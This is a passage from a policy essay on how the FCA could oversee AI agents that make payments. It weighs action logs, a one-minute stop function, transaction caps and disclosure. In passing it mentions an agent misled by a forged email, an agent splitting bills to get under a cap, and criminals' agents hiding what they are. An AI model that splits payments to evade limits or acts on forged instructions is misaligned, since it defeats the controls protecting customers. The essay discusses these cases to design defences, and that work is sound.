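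The rule should specify what an investigator must be able to reconstruct from the log, but not which software the firm uses. Customers can generally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event, and sometimes later, so keeping the log for only a few months would not be enough. The main objection is privacy, because a log of everything an agent reads would include customers' emails. The firm could keep only the passages the agent relied on and restrict who can see them. A bank can't log what a customer's own assistant has read, so the rule would have to bind whoever runs the agent.

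Requiring **a stop function** is justified because agents act quickly. The example agent takes about 47 actions a minute, and a payment can leave an account within seconds. The FCA could require that staff can halt new actions within one minute at any hour, and that each customer can stop her own agent without relying on it to comply. An inspector could check both with a simple timed test. The Knight case suggests that the FCA should also require practice, since people under pressure may switch off the wrong thing.

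The rule shouldn't require a complete shutdown every time. The firm knows its product better than the FCA does, so it should decide which parts to stop and how to pay urgent bills in the meantime.

**Transaction caps** are harder to prescribe because customers' balances differ. Under a £250 cap on payments without confirmation, one mistaken payment could cost a customer with £260 almost everything, but a customer with £10,000 only 2.5%. Fixed amounts also become outdated. The UK limit on contactless card payments rose from £10 in 2007 to £100 by 2021, and the FCA later decided to let firms set their own limits from March 2026.

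The FCA could instead follow the algorithmic trading rules and require a type of cap, but let the firm set and explain the amounts. Each agent would need a limit on each payment and on total payments per period. The payment system would enforce both limits and count related payments together, so that the agent couldn't avoid a limit by splitting a bill. The firm should also have to set a limit across all customers, because one flaw could affect them all at once. Knight's losses grew because nothing blocked orders once its total position became too large. For the example agent, a sudden jump in payments to new payees could trigger an automatic pause.

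Firms might respond by setting caps so high that they have no effect. A supervisor can test for this by asking how many customers could lose a week's essential spending without exceeding the cap. If 30,000 could, the firm has installed the control without protecting those customers.

**Disclosure** that a customer is dealing with an agent is the easiest control to require and would probably prevent the least harm. The EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. A similar UK rule would cost little and would help a customer who phones about a missing payment and wants to speak to a person. But customers of the example agent chose it because it is an agent, and a notice wouldn't have prevented any of the five harms on the firm's original list, including the forged email and the misread nursery bill.

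Disclosure may be more useful in the other direction, when a customer's own assistant contacts her bank. The bank could then check what she has authorised the assistant to do, or delay an unusual payment. No bank can arrange this alone, because assistants would need a common way to identify themselves and prove their authority. The regulator doesn't yet know which method works best, so it would be too early to prescribe one. It could ask banks and AI companies to develop and test a shared standard, then make it compulsory once it works. Banks would still need their usual fraud checks, since a criminal's agent is unlikely to identify itself honestly.
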